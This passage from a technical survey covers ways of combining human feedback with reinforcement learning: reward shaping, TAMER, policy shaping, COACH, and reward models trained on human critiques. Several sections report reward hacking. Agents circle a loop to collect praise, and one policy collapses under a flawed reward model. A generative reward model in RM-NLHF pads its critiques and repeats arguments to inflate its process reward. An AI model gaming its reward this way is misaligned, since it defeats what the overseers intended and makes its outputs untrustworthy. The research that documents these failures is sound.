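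$$\frac{0.9 \times 3}{1 - 0.9^2} = 14.2$$

and the best policy is to circle for praise. Any bonus above 2.11 has this effect. A trainer who disapproved of the walk to B just as strongly would prevent it, but *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes human feedback as positively biased. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the central theoretical insight of this line of research that human feedback is not a task reward.

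Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which fixed bonuses are safe. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ has to be a difference of potentials:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and zero to the end of an episode. The amount added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

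In the two-state loop, let $\Phi$ be 3 for A and 0 for B. Walking to A then earns a bonus of 2.7, and walking away from A brings a penalty of 3. Leaving at once is worth 7 and circling forever is worth −3, the same gap of 10 as without the bonus. Without discounting, the bonuses around any cycle have to sum to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

Conversely, for any fixed bonus that is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. A designer who knows nothing else about the task can therefore rely only on differences of potentials. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task, as a bonus of 1 would be in the two-state loop.

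Raw approval is generally not a difference of potentials, but the theorem covers only fixed bonuses, and Knox and Stone required the bonus to fade. They multiplied it by 0.98 after every episode. At that rate, a bonus of 3 in the two-state loop would fall below 2.11 after 18 episodes, and leaving would be the best policy again. In the limit, only the environment reward remains. The agent still has to unlearn the values it inflated earlier, which it can do only if it keeps trying other actions. If the bonus shrinks only when an episode ends, it never shrinks for an agent that circles forever. A time limit or an occasional random action solves this.

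Action biasing avoids the trap in this example even at full weight. The approval for walking from B to A counts only when the agent is in B, where it has no alternative. In A the trainer expressed no preference, so the agent follows $Q$ and leaves.

### Mountain Car and cart pole

For the 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone used approval models from two of the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. One trainer ranked near the middle of the group, and the other was the most successful. Knox and Stone ran each combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes, and reported each method's results at the best of the four to six weights they tried.

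Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both approval models, and control sharing came second. Only these two methods earned more than an agent that simply followed the better approval model. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also did better than SARSA alone with both models, but by a smaller margin.

The starting action values made a large difference. SARSA alone learned best when they were all 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. The value of each action the agent tries then drops below the values of untried actions, so the agent explores. This effect is harmful with human guidance, because the agent tries the approved actions first and their values drop first. Nearly all the combinations worked better with pessimistic starting values of about −120, roughly the worst score of a good policy. A good action then gains value when the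 agent takes it.

To check whether the combined agents were simply reaching SARSA's eventual level sooner, Knox and Stone ran SARSA 10 more times for 1,000 episodes each. Over the last 100 episodes, it averaged −102.8 with optimistic starting values and −98.8 with pessimistic ones. Almost all the pessimistic combinations that had beaten SARSA after 500 episodes also beat these scores, with half the training. The check is less conclusive than it sounds because they had tuned SARSA for total reward over 500 episodes, not its final level. The comparison also leaves out the episodes in which people trained the approval models.

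Knox and Stone repeated the Mountain Car test in 2012 and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. One of them trained the only approval model used for cart pole. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both SARSA alone and TAMER alone, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing met this standard on both tasks. Q augmentation met it on cart pole but earned significantly less reward than those two methods. Reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight they tested.

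Their explanation is that guiding the choice of action leaves value learning intact. Researchers usually add a shaping bonus to steer exploration, but the bonus does so only indirectly, by what Knox and Stone call "precariously tampering with the reward signal". Action biasing and control sharing steer exploration directly, so the agent visits the states a person would choose but learns only from real rewards. Q augmentation affects both action choice and value learning, and its results were in between.

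The explanation fits the results, but they come from four methods on two small tasks with one learning algorithm. They also apply only to agents that learn action values. Knox and Stone excluded methods that search for a policy directly, a category that includes GRPO.

In the same paper, the trainer could step in while SARSA was already learning. The weight on predicted human approval rose in recently trained parts of the state space and faded elsewhere. An author was again the trainer. Action biasing and control sharing both beat SARSA, and even the weakest result on cart pole was almost twice SARSA's reward, but three runs per condition were too few to show statistical significance. Control sharing also had a drawback in live training because it jumps between two policies, which can produce erratic behaviour that is hard for a trainer to judge.

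### Deep networks

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that reads the screen of the Atari game Bowling. A network normally needs far more data than one person can provide, so they first trained most of it to compress and reconstruct game images, which requires no feedback, and then reused each of the trainer's signals in many updates. Nine people trained one agent each for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals per session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. A trainer's skill at the game therefore doesn't limit the agent's, since people can recognise a good shot that they couldn't make. The original TAMER, tested with five trainers, learned nothing useful from the same images.

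Deep TAMER does not use the game score. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) added the environment reward through action biasing. One network learns $Q$ from the reward by deep Q-learning (DQN), a second learns $\hat H$ from human feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest $Q + w\hat H$. The weight $w$ decreases slightly at every step, so it falls even if an episode never ends.

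In the two main tests, a small maze and a taxi task, a program simulated the trainer's feedback. It gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise, with random delays and omissions. Adding this feedback to the reward beat plain DQN only when the feedback arrived immediately, and the advantage disappeared with a delay of up to two steps. DQN-TAMER learned faster and was the least affected by sparse or delayed feedback. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the reward.

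The delay result supports the case against reward shaping, because a late signal adds the bonus to the wrong action's reward and the error then spreads through the value estimates. But the comparison is not quite even, because DQN-TAMER trains its approval model on a window of recent actions to allow for the delay, while the shaping agent treats each signal as immediate.

Simulated trainers are also easier to learn from than people. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* warns that a rule based on distance to the goal may not represent human feedback, which changes over time and depends on the agent's current behavior. The agent also gains nothing by circling under this rule, because any closed path has a step away from the goal for every step closer. The only person in the study by Arakawa and colleagues took part in a demonstration with a robot car.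 A happy face on camera counted as +1 and an angry or sad one as −1, and the sign was wrong about 15% of the time. They report that the car still learned its maze.

### Live feedback since 2024

Recent work with real people has returned to adding feedback to the reward. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithm. Each watched an agent and moved the mouse over a scale to give a continuous rating at every step. The agent learned from the sum of this rating and the environment reward. A second network learned to imitate the ratings and replaced the person after 10 minutes. The method raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same kind of learner without human feedback.

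The main reason for plain addition was convenience, since any standard algorithm can learn from the sum. Action biasing would also be awkward in these tasks. In one, an agent searching a maze for treasure can choose any point as its next destination, so it can't score them all.

The continuous ratings probably help too. A binary rating takes only a quick key press, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that binary ratings carry less information, so training needs more of them. The treasure task's rewards also offer some protection against circling. The agent gets 10 for reaching the treasure and loses 1 per step. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so even constant full approval only cancels the step penalty.

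In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied what happens after the person stops giving feedback. They reused the recorded ratings of the same 50 people and found that near-identical situations at different times often received very different scores. Trainers may praise exploration at first but penalise it once they expect results. A network that learns to predict the raw scores has to average these conflicting scores.

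Pref-GUIDE instead compares ratings within a five-second window, in which a person's standard should be roughly constant. Ten ratings give 45 pairs, and a pair counts as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range. A reward model then learns from the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In a second version, the reward models learned from each of the 50 people vote on every pair, and a final model learns from the averaged votes.

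With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the single-person version beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure task. The voting version did best throughout, and in the treasure task and a hide-and-seek task it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. Both versions change only the second phase of training, so the agent still learns from the sum of raw ratings and environment reward while the person is present.

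Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, replaced key presses with brain activity. When people see a mistake, an electroencephalogram (EEG) shows a characteristic response. A decoder estimates the probability $p_t$ that an observer perceived an error, and the reward becomes

$$r' = r + w\,(0.5 - p_t)$$

A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. It succeeded in 22% of attempts with the environment reward alone, 37% with a feedback weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. The standard deviations were large, at around 40 percentage points. Kim and colleagues report fewer collisions at small to moderate weights, but their figures show this only at 0.3, where the average was 2.41, compared with 2.54 without feedback. At 0.1 and 0.2 the arm collided more often than without feedback.

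The EEG came from a public dataset, published in 2019, of 12 people observing other robot actions, so nobody watched this arm as it learned. The paper does not explain how recorded responses were matched to the arm's new movements, so it is unclear how much the bonus reflects a human judgement of what the arm did. The result is weak evidence that live brain signals would help.

According to *EvoHIL* (2026), recent systems for training physical robots let an operator take over the controls, correct unsafe movements and confirm when the task is complete. The environment reward comes from a camera-based classifier that recognises success. Developers usually freeze this classifier before training, so it can reward failures if the robot's surroundings change. EvoHIL uses the operator's confirmations to keep updating the classifier. It adds no shaping bonus, so the operator's judgement affects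 only the reward for completing the task.

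## Treating critiques as evidence about the policy

An approval model stores praise as a number, and someone must then decide how many points of reward that number equals. Two approaches avoid this decision by modelling what the trainer meant. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that trainers are usually commenting on whether an action improves on the agent's current behaviour.

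### Counting labels

Suppose that a label is right with probability $C$, and that before any labels arrive an action is as likely to be good as bad. Each "good" label then multiplies the odds that the action is good by $C/(1-C)$, and each "bad" label divides them by the same amount. Opposite labels cancel, so only the net count $\Delta$ of good minus bad labels matters:

$$\Pr(a \text{ is good in } s) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

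With $C = 0.8$, a net of two good labels gives $0.64/0.68$, or about 0.94, and a net of two bad labels gives 0.06. If $C$ is 0.5, the labels are random, and the formula returns 0.5 however many there are. For a single label, this estimate is the same as the one in Judah and colleagues' loss with an error rate of $1-C$ and a $\delta$ of 0.5.

In their experiments Griffith and colleagues use a stricter version, which assumes that each state has exactly one best action. Praise for one action then counts against all the others:

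$$\pi_F(a \mid s) \;\propto\; C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a}$$

If one of four actions has two net good labels and the others have none, it gets a weight of 16 and the others get 1 each, so its probability is 16/19, or about 0.84.

### Multiplying two policies

The environment reward provides a second opinion. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each action's value instead of a single estimate. Sampling from these distributions many times and counting how often each action comes out on top gives $\pi_R(a \mid s)$, the probability that the action is best according to the reward. The agent multiplies the two policies and rescales the result to sum to one:

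$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_R(a \mid s)\,\pi_F(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b}\pi_R(b \mid s)\,\pi_F(b \mid s)}$$

Suppose experience assigns probabilities of 0.1 to "up", 0.3 to "down", 0.4 to "left" and 0.2 to "right", and that "up" has two net good labels at $C = 0.8$. The products of the reward-based and label-based probabilities are in the ratio 1.6 : 0.3 : 0.4 : 0.2, so the agent goes up with probability 0.64. If further experience cuts the reward-based probability of "up" to 0.01, the combined probability drops to about 0.14, although the labels haven't changed.

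Taking logarithms shows what has happened to the interpolation weight:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi_R(a \mid s) + \Delta_a \log\frac{C}{1-C} + \text{constant}$$

This resembles action biasing, with log-probabilities in place of action values and a multiplier that follows from $C$. Each net label adds 1.39 at $C = 0.8$ but only 0.20 at $C = 0.55$, so about seven labels from the worse teacher match one from the better teacher. In a state with no labels, the agent follows the reward alone. The method also needs no annealing, because the evidence from reward grows with experience while old labels keep the same weight.

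A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels essentially converts them to values after all. That is fair as a description of the arithmetic, but $\Delta$ affects only the state where the trainer gave the label. A reward bonus also raises the value of every state that leads there, which is how an agent starts circling to collect more praise. Griffith and colleagues found such loops when they tested reward shaping, and in Frogger they had to cut the bonus to a single point to stop them.

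The claim that $C$ is the only parameter needs some qualification, because the researchers also tuned an exploration setting by hand for each game. They did this because Bayesian Q-learning becomes certain too quickly, and an overconfident $\pi_R$ outweighs the labels. Repeated labels are also less independent than the formula assumes. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. At $C = 0.8$, making the same mistake five times produces odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the wrong judgment.

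### Simulated and human teachers

Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher on small grid versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where Bayesian Q-learning alone scores 0 and the maximum possible reward scores 1, policy shaping with perfect labels after every action reached 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Action biasing reached 0.58 and 0.16, though it did better than policy shaping in one of the tests with imperfect labels. The researchers made the one-best-action assumption hold by subtracting 10 points for any action that tied with the labelled one.

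On a larger Frogger board, with settings carried over from the small one, policy shaping still helped, but action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping had almost no effect. The weights in those three methods fade at a preset rate, which must be lowered when the agent needs longer to learn.

Cederborg and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people, who labelled recorded Pac-Man games. They set $C$ to 0.7 and dropped the one-best-action assumption. Without that assumption, praise is much weaker, because good labels can at most double an action's weight, from 0.5 for an unlabelled action to nearly 1. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

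| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated teacher because it knew one winning policy and marked other ways of winning as wrong. But the recordings were fixed, so the experiment could not show how people respond to an agent that changes as they teach it.

Krening and Feigh had participants train agents live and found that an agent following spoken advice earned more reward and caused less frustration than one using policy shaping, possibly because a policy-shaping agent acts on probabilities. In their earlier work, people became more frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to be ignoring them.

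Counting labels also requires the agent to return to the same states, which rarely happens in continuous tasks. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network to estimate from noisy labels whether an action is optimal. In simulation, their method matched or beat the baselines on average.

### Feedback that depends on the current policy

Policy shaping assumes that an action deserves the same label whenever it occurs in a given state. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with paid online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. Each worker watched three episodes. In the first two, some workers saw the dog behave badly, some saw it behave well, and others saw it take a mediocre route that avoided the forbidden area but wasn't the shortest. In the third, all workers saw the dog take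 the mediocre route.

People praised or punished an identical step depending on how their dog had behaved earlier. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating for the first step of the last episode was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been mediocre all along, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that an action's advantage is a good model of human feedback. Their data only partly support this. When a dog repeats its usual step, the advantage is zero, but people punished the consistently mediocre dog at least as much as the one that had got worse. The participants seem to have considered both the ideal route and the dog's record.

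Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, found a similar effect in studies with 900 online workers. In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated a moderately skilled agent lower just after watching an expert and higher just after watching a beginner. Ramesh and colleagues treat this as a bias in perception rather than a teaching strategy. Their participants were rating recordings, so they had no learner to improve.

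If the advantage model is roughly right, praise should shrink as the agent improves. For example, if three actions are worth 10, 6 and 0, the middle action has an advantage of +6 while the agent nearly always picks the worst. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, the middle action's advantage is −4, and the best action's advantage has fallen from +10 to 0. MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers do this deliberately, rewarding a rough attempt at first and later only the finished trick. They call this strategy "policy shaping", a name Griffith and colleagues use for an unrelated method.

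### The COACH update

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, puts the trainer's signal $f$ where a policy-gradient algorithm would use its estimated advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Praise makes the judged action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged. For example, a policy can store a preference for each action and turn these preferences into probabilities with a softmax. With a step size of 0.05, praise of +1 then raises the action's preference by 0.035 if its probability is 0.3, but by only 0.0025 if its probability is 0.95.

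The update converges to a local optimum if the feedback averages $Q(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v$ can be any function of the state alone. A trainer can therefore be equally generous towards every action in a state without biasing the update. Trainers can't see the policy, so they must judge it from what the agent does.

For a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, COACH assigns each feedback signal to the action taken six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, and gives some credit to the actions before it. For the ordinary signals, +1 and −1, this credit halves for roughly each half second further back. Credit from a +4 signal takes nearly four minutes to halve, so it can reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

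One of the paper's authors used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and shuttling between a ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. This shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but a test with one expert trainer gives little evidence of how well other people would do.

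None of these experiments used an environment reward. MacGlashan and colleagues expect adding one to be straightforward but left it for future work, so there is less evidence for combining reward and human feedback with COACH than with policy shaping. The obvious way to combine them would be to estimate an advantage $\hat A$ from the reward and update with $\hat A + w f$, which keeps the feedback out of the value estimate.

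### What goes wrong with a fixed reward

Feedback from real people does create an incentive to circle for praise. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 online workers to judge single steps by virtual dogs learning to walk along a path to a house. For 36 of them, the feedback around a six-step loop through the garden had a positive total, so a dog that only wanted treats would have kept circling. The scale's labels alone do not explain this result. In a follow-up reported by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 36 of 40 people produced loops with a positive total when the scale offered shocks and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did when it offered only scolding and praise.

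Diminishing feedback causes problems even without a loop. TAMER treats each signal as a sample of a fixed quantity, so praise that is milder than predicted lowers the prediction. Suppose it predicts an approval of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer gives +1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to $4 + 0.5(1 - 4) = 2.5$, so the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this reversal on the TurtleBot by giving it large rewards for staying and then a small one. Under COACH, the small reward would have strengthened the behaviour.

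Ramesh and colleagues scaled down the game's reward as the agent's best score rose, to simulate trainers who become less generous as the agent improves. When the scaling changed exponentially with every new high score, the final Breakout score fell from 24.2 to 0.3. Slower changes were sometimes harmless or helpful. In Beam Rider, one schedule raised the score from 489 to 1,107. The damage seems to occur when rewards shrink faster than the value estimates can adjust, since multiplying every reward by the same positive constant would leave the best policy unchanged.

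### When the trainer falls silent

A trainer may stop giving feedback because the agent no longer needs help. In policy shaping, silence leaves the feedback counts unchanged. In COACH, silence also leaves the policy unchanged, and the advantage model predicts it, because an action's advantage falls to zero once the agent has mastered it. A reward learner that records silence as zero will gradually lower its estimate of a correct action's reward.

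A fourth way to read critiques depends on the trainer's habits. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, classified participants by when they gave feedback. They counted 125 who mostly praised correct actions and ignored mistakes, 93 who responded to both, 6 who mostly punished, and 3 who rarely responded.

When a trainer mostly praises, silence suggests that the action was wrong. Suppose the trainer misjudges 10% of actions, praises 90% of those that seem right and punishes 10% of those that seem wrong. Silence then follows a correct action 18% of the time and a wrong one 82% of the time, so it shifts the odds against the action by a factor of about 4.6. An algorithm that inferred each trainer's habits learned a completely correct policy in 50% of live sessions, compared with 23% for a version with fixed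 assumptions. But the algorithm treats those habits as constant, so if the trainer stops praising because the agent has mastered the task, each silence counts as evidence against a correct action.

Trainers' observed feedback falls between the predictions for a fixed label and for pure advantage. Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days, and the dog behaved perfectly on days six and seven. Praise for correct steps declined from day three but stayed positive. It would not have declined if it were a fixed label, and it would have stopped once the dog was perfect if it were pure advantage. Tiredness could explain the decline, but not the change from praise to punishment in the study by MacGlashan and colleagues. Loftin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trainers gave more feedback when the learner made mistakes, which suggests that quiet trainers are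 often still paying attention.

In the Pac-Man study, people were silent about 30% of the time, and learning improved when the agent took silence to mean "good". This held even when the teachers had been told the agent would take silence to mean "bad". Cederborg and colleagues caution that the recorded play was better than random, so approving everything would have helped anyway.

The two methods differ most when a trainer raises their standards. If a mediocre action has five net good labels, policy shaping needs five bad ones to return it to neutral, whereas COACH starts to discourage it at the first criticism. Policy shaping's accumulated labels also protect it from a brief run of mistaken ones, which COACH would act on immediately.

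### In language models

The product rule has a close counterpart in language-model training. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, aim for the policy

$$\pi(y \mid x, c^{+}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c^{+} \mid x, y)$$

where $c^{+}$ is a favourable comment and $p$ is the probability that answer $y$ would receive it. The comments can come from people or from a generative reward model. The model first learns to produce answers given the comments they received, including mixed and negative ones. To get a good answer, the user puts the comment they would like to be able to make before the prompt. In pilot experiments the method matched or surpassed GRPO. If the starting model has already learned from rewards, the formula combines reward and critique much as policy shaping does.

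Luo and colleagues also prove that this policy maximizes an ordinary reward objective with a drift penalty, where the reward is $\log p(c^{+} \mid x, y)$. So when the whole answer is a single action, treating a critique as evidence and treating it as reward can lead to the same policy. There is no later state to return to, so there is no loop to exploit. The distinction matters again for language-model agents that take many steps.

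Methods called "policy shaping" don't all estimate whether a label is right. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) uses the name for a function, $x/(x+\gamma)$, that gives more weight to improbable tokens in answers revised after feedback.

GRPO partly builds in COACH's idea by subtracting the group's average score, so it rewards an answer only for beating the policy's other attempts. The subtraction cancels the effect of a rater becoming stricter by the same amount towards every answer in a group, but it can't correct for standards that shift partway through the group.

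## Using human critiques to train the reward model

Human critiques can also improve the reward model. Most of this work is on generative reward models, which can write a wrong critique even when their verdict is right.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two models chose the same answer as a human expert, but only one gave similar reasons. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred answer B because answer A never named the product, used hashtags and ran over the limit. The expert also noted one fault in B. OpenAI's o3-mini chose B too, but it praised B's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length, and it matched none of the expert's four points. The stronger o3 checked the length and matched three. An outcome reward would give both models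 a 1 because both chose B.

### How often the reasons are wrong

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026) measured how often models reach the correct verdict but give a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers and wrote down their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each generated critique with the human one. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. On maths problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, because a model is unlikely to guess the right answer from so many possible ones.

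"Flawed" here means that the critique missed the reasons a person considered decisive, so a flawed critique is not necessarily wrong. The rate also depends on how the critiques are checked. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same dataset, using a newer model as the checker and reference critiques that merged several people's comments.

Training a reward model on verdicts alone seems to make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 40% to 47%. Wang and colleagues found that reasons praising one answer without comparing it with the other made up 18% of their model's reasons before training and 62% afterwards.

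Flawed critiques from the reward model can harm the policy. Lai and colleagues trained one policy with each of two reward models. The models had nearly equal accuracy (74.1% and 74.7%) but different rates of flawed critiques (40% and 59%). Both policies earned steadily more reward, but on outside tests the first kept improving while the second collapsed, a case of reward hacking. The two reward models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the flawed critiques caused the collapse.

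### Critiques as input and as a second task

An early idea was to give the reward model a critique to read. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had language models write a critique $z$ of each answer, and trained an ordinary scoring model on the answer and critique together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c, z_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r, z_r) - m\big)$$

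This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the critiques added and a margin $m$, which is larger when the person strongly preferred one answer. People supplied the preferences but not the critiques.

With 5,000 preference pairs, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of a reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter base model from 72% to 85% on reasoning questions. Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. However, bad critiques from a small Llama model cut the reasoning accuracy of the smallest reward model from 55% to 43%. When the researchers started from a fine-tuned version of the 35-billion-parameter model, even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered accuracy on four of the five test sets. Oddly, all but one of the trained reward models scored below 40% on everyday chat, where random guessing would score 50%.

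Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, taught one model both to write critiques and to score answers, for questions about images and videos. The training objective adds two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x, y) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c, z_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r, z_r)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to reproduce a reference critique word by word, and the second trains it to score a response after reading a critique. More than 50 annotators explained their rankings in writing, but their comments were short, and training on them directly brought no significant improvement. GPT-4o therefore expanded the comments into the reference critiques, under instructions to add nothing speculative. During training, the scoring part read these references so that the model's early mistakes wouldn't affect the scores. In use, it reads only the model's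 own critiques, which may be worse than any it was trained on.

A more basic weakness of imitating human critiques is that the training loss covers every word and gives the decisive reason no more weight than the phrasing around it. In a later test in *EnGRICH*, training one small model to imitate 12,000 human critiques and their verdicts made it a slightly worse judge.

### Rewarding the reasons a person gave

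RM-NLHF, the method proposed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, lets the reward model write its own critiques and gives it extra reward when the main reasons agree with a person's. For a pair of answers with a human critique, one round of training works like this:

1. The reward model writes eight judgements, each consisting of a critique and a verdict.
2. GPT-5 mini picks out the core arguments in the human critique and in each generated one. A core argument is a reason strong enough to settle the choice by itself. If the human critique points to a fatal error, only that error counts.
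3. GPT-5 mini counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer.
4. The matches give an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's arguments that match) and recall (the share of the person's arguments that the model found). An F1 above 0.5 earns a process reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
5. GRPO updates the reward model with the total reward.

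If the person gave two core arguments and the model gives three, of which one matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. That earns nothing. With two matches F1 would be 0.8, and the critique would earn the process reward. The total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + w\,R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

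where $w$ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose $w$ is 1 and a group has four judgements. One reaches the right verdict with a sound critique, one reaches it with a flawed critique, and two are wrong. Under an outcome reward, both correct judgements get an advantage of +1. Adding the process reward changes this to +1.51 for the one with the sound critique and +0.30 for the one with the flawed critique. The change is bigger when all four verdicts are right and two of the critiques are sound. The outcome reward then gives no learning signal, while the combined reward gives +1 to the judgements with sound critiques and −1 to those with flawed ones. Any positive $w$ gives the same advantages in this case, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

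The process reward depends on GPT-5 mini's ability to tell a sound critique from a flawed one. To test this, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when it had no human critique for comparison, and 86% of the time when it compared core arguments with those of the human critique. Even at 86%, about one process reward in seven is wrong, and 49 cases give only a rough estimate.

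The most accurate check in this test used Gemini 2.5 Pro to match arguments and computed recall over all of them. It agreed with the labels 94% of the time. But when the researchers used recall as the reward, the model learned to write as many criticisms as it could, and benchmark accuracy fell while the training reward rose. If a person made two arguments, a critique with 20 arguments that includes both has perfect recall, but its F1 is only 0.18.

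The model continued to hack the reward after the switch to F1. Late in long runs, it began repeating the same argument, and the process reward rose while the verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the checker to look for repetition first and give any repetitive critique a zero.

### Outcome gating

The RM-NLHF formula gives a wrong verdict 0 however good the critique is. The researchers justify this outcome gating, which the paper calls outcome regularization, by noting that wrong verdicts almost never come with a sound critique. That is close to true by construction, because a critique counts as sound only if it agrees with a human-written one, which in these cases supports the opposite verdict.

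Results from training without the gate support it better. In RM-NLHF's runs, the ungated model did equally well at first but later stagnated or declined. Wang and colleagues went further and rewarded matching reasons without any outcome reward. Their model's verdicts stopped agreeing with its own critiques because nothing in the reward connected the two.

A drawback of gating is that if the human label is wrong, a careful critique that disagrees with it gets a 0, just as a careless one would.

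### Pairs without a human critique

Most preference data has no written reasons. In RM-NLHF's main experiment, about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs came with a human critique. For the rest, an auxiliary model called MetaRM reads the prompt, both answers and the generated critique, and predicts the total reward $\hat R$. It learns this from the pairs that do have human critiques. On the other pairs a correct verdict then earns

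$$1 + \max(0,\ \hat R - 1)$$

so a prediction of 1.4 adds 0.4 and a prediction of 0.8 adds nothing. A wrong verdict still earns 0.

The reward model's critiques change as it learns, so a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate over time. RM-NLHF therefore updates MetaRM at every step, just before using it. In a smaller test with human critiques for half the pairs, these updates raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 55.5% with one base model and from 62.7% to 63.6% with another. Using MetaRM's prediction as the whole reward, with no separate check of the verdict, slightly raised the first model's accuracy but lowered the second's to 61.4%.

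A simpler method would drop MetaRM and give the process reward where a human critique exists and the plain outcome reward elsewhere. This version averaged about 2 points below the full method with each base model. The paper calls it "catastrophic" because it did worse than using the outcome reward on all the pairs, but that word is too strong for an effect of this size.

The researchers blame conflicting reward signals. The conflict is probably that training discourages a lazy critique on half the pairs but reinforces it on the other half whenever the verdict is correct. Higher rewards on one kind of pair can't by themselves explain the conflict, because GRPO compares judgements only with others on the same pair.

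### What RM-NLHF gains

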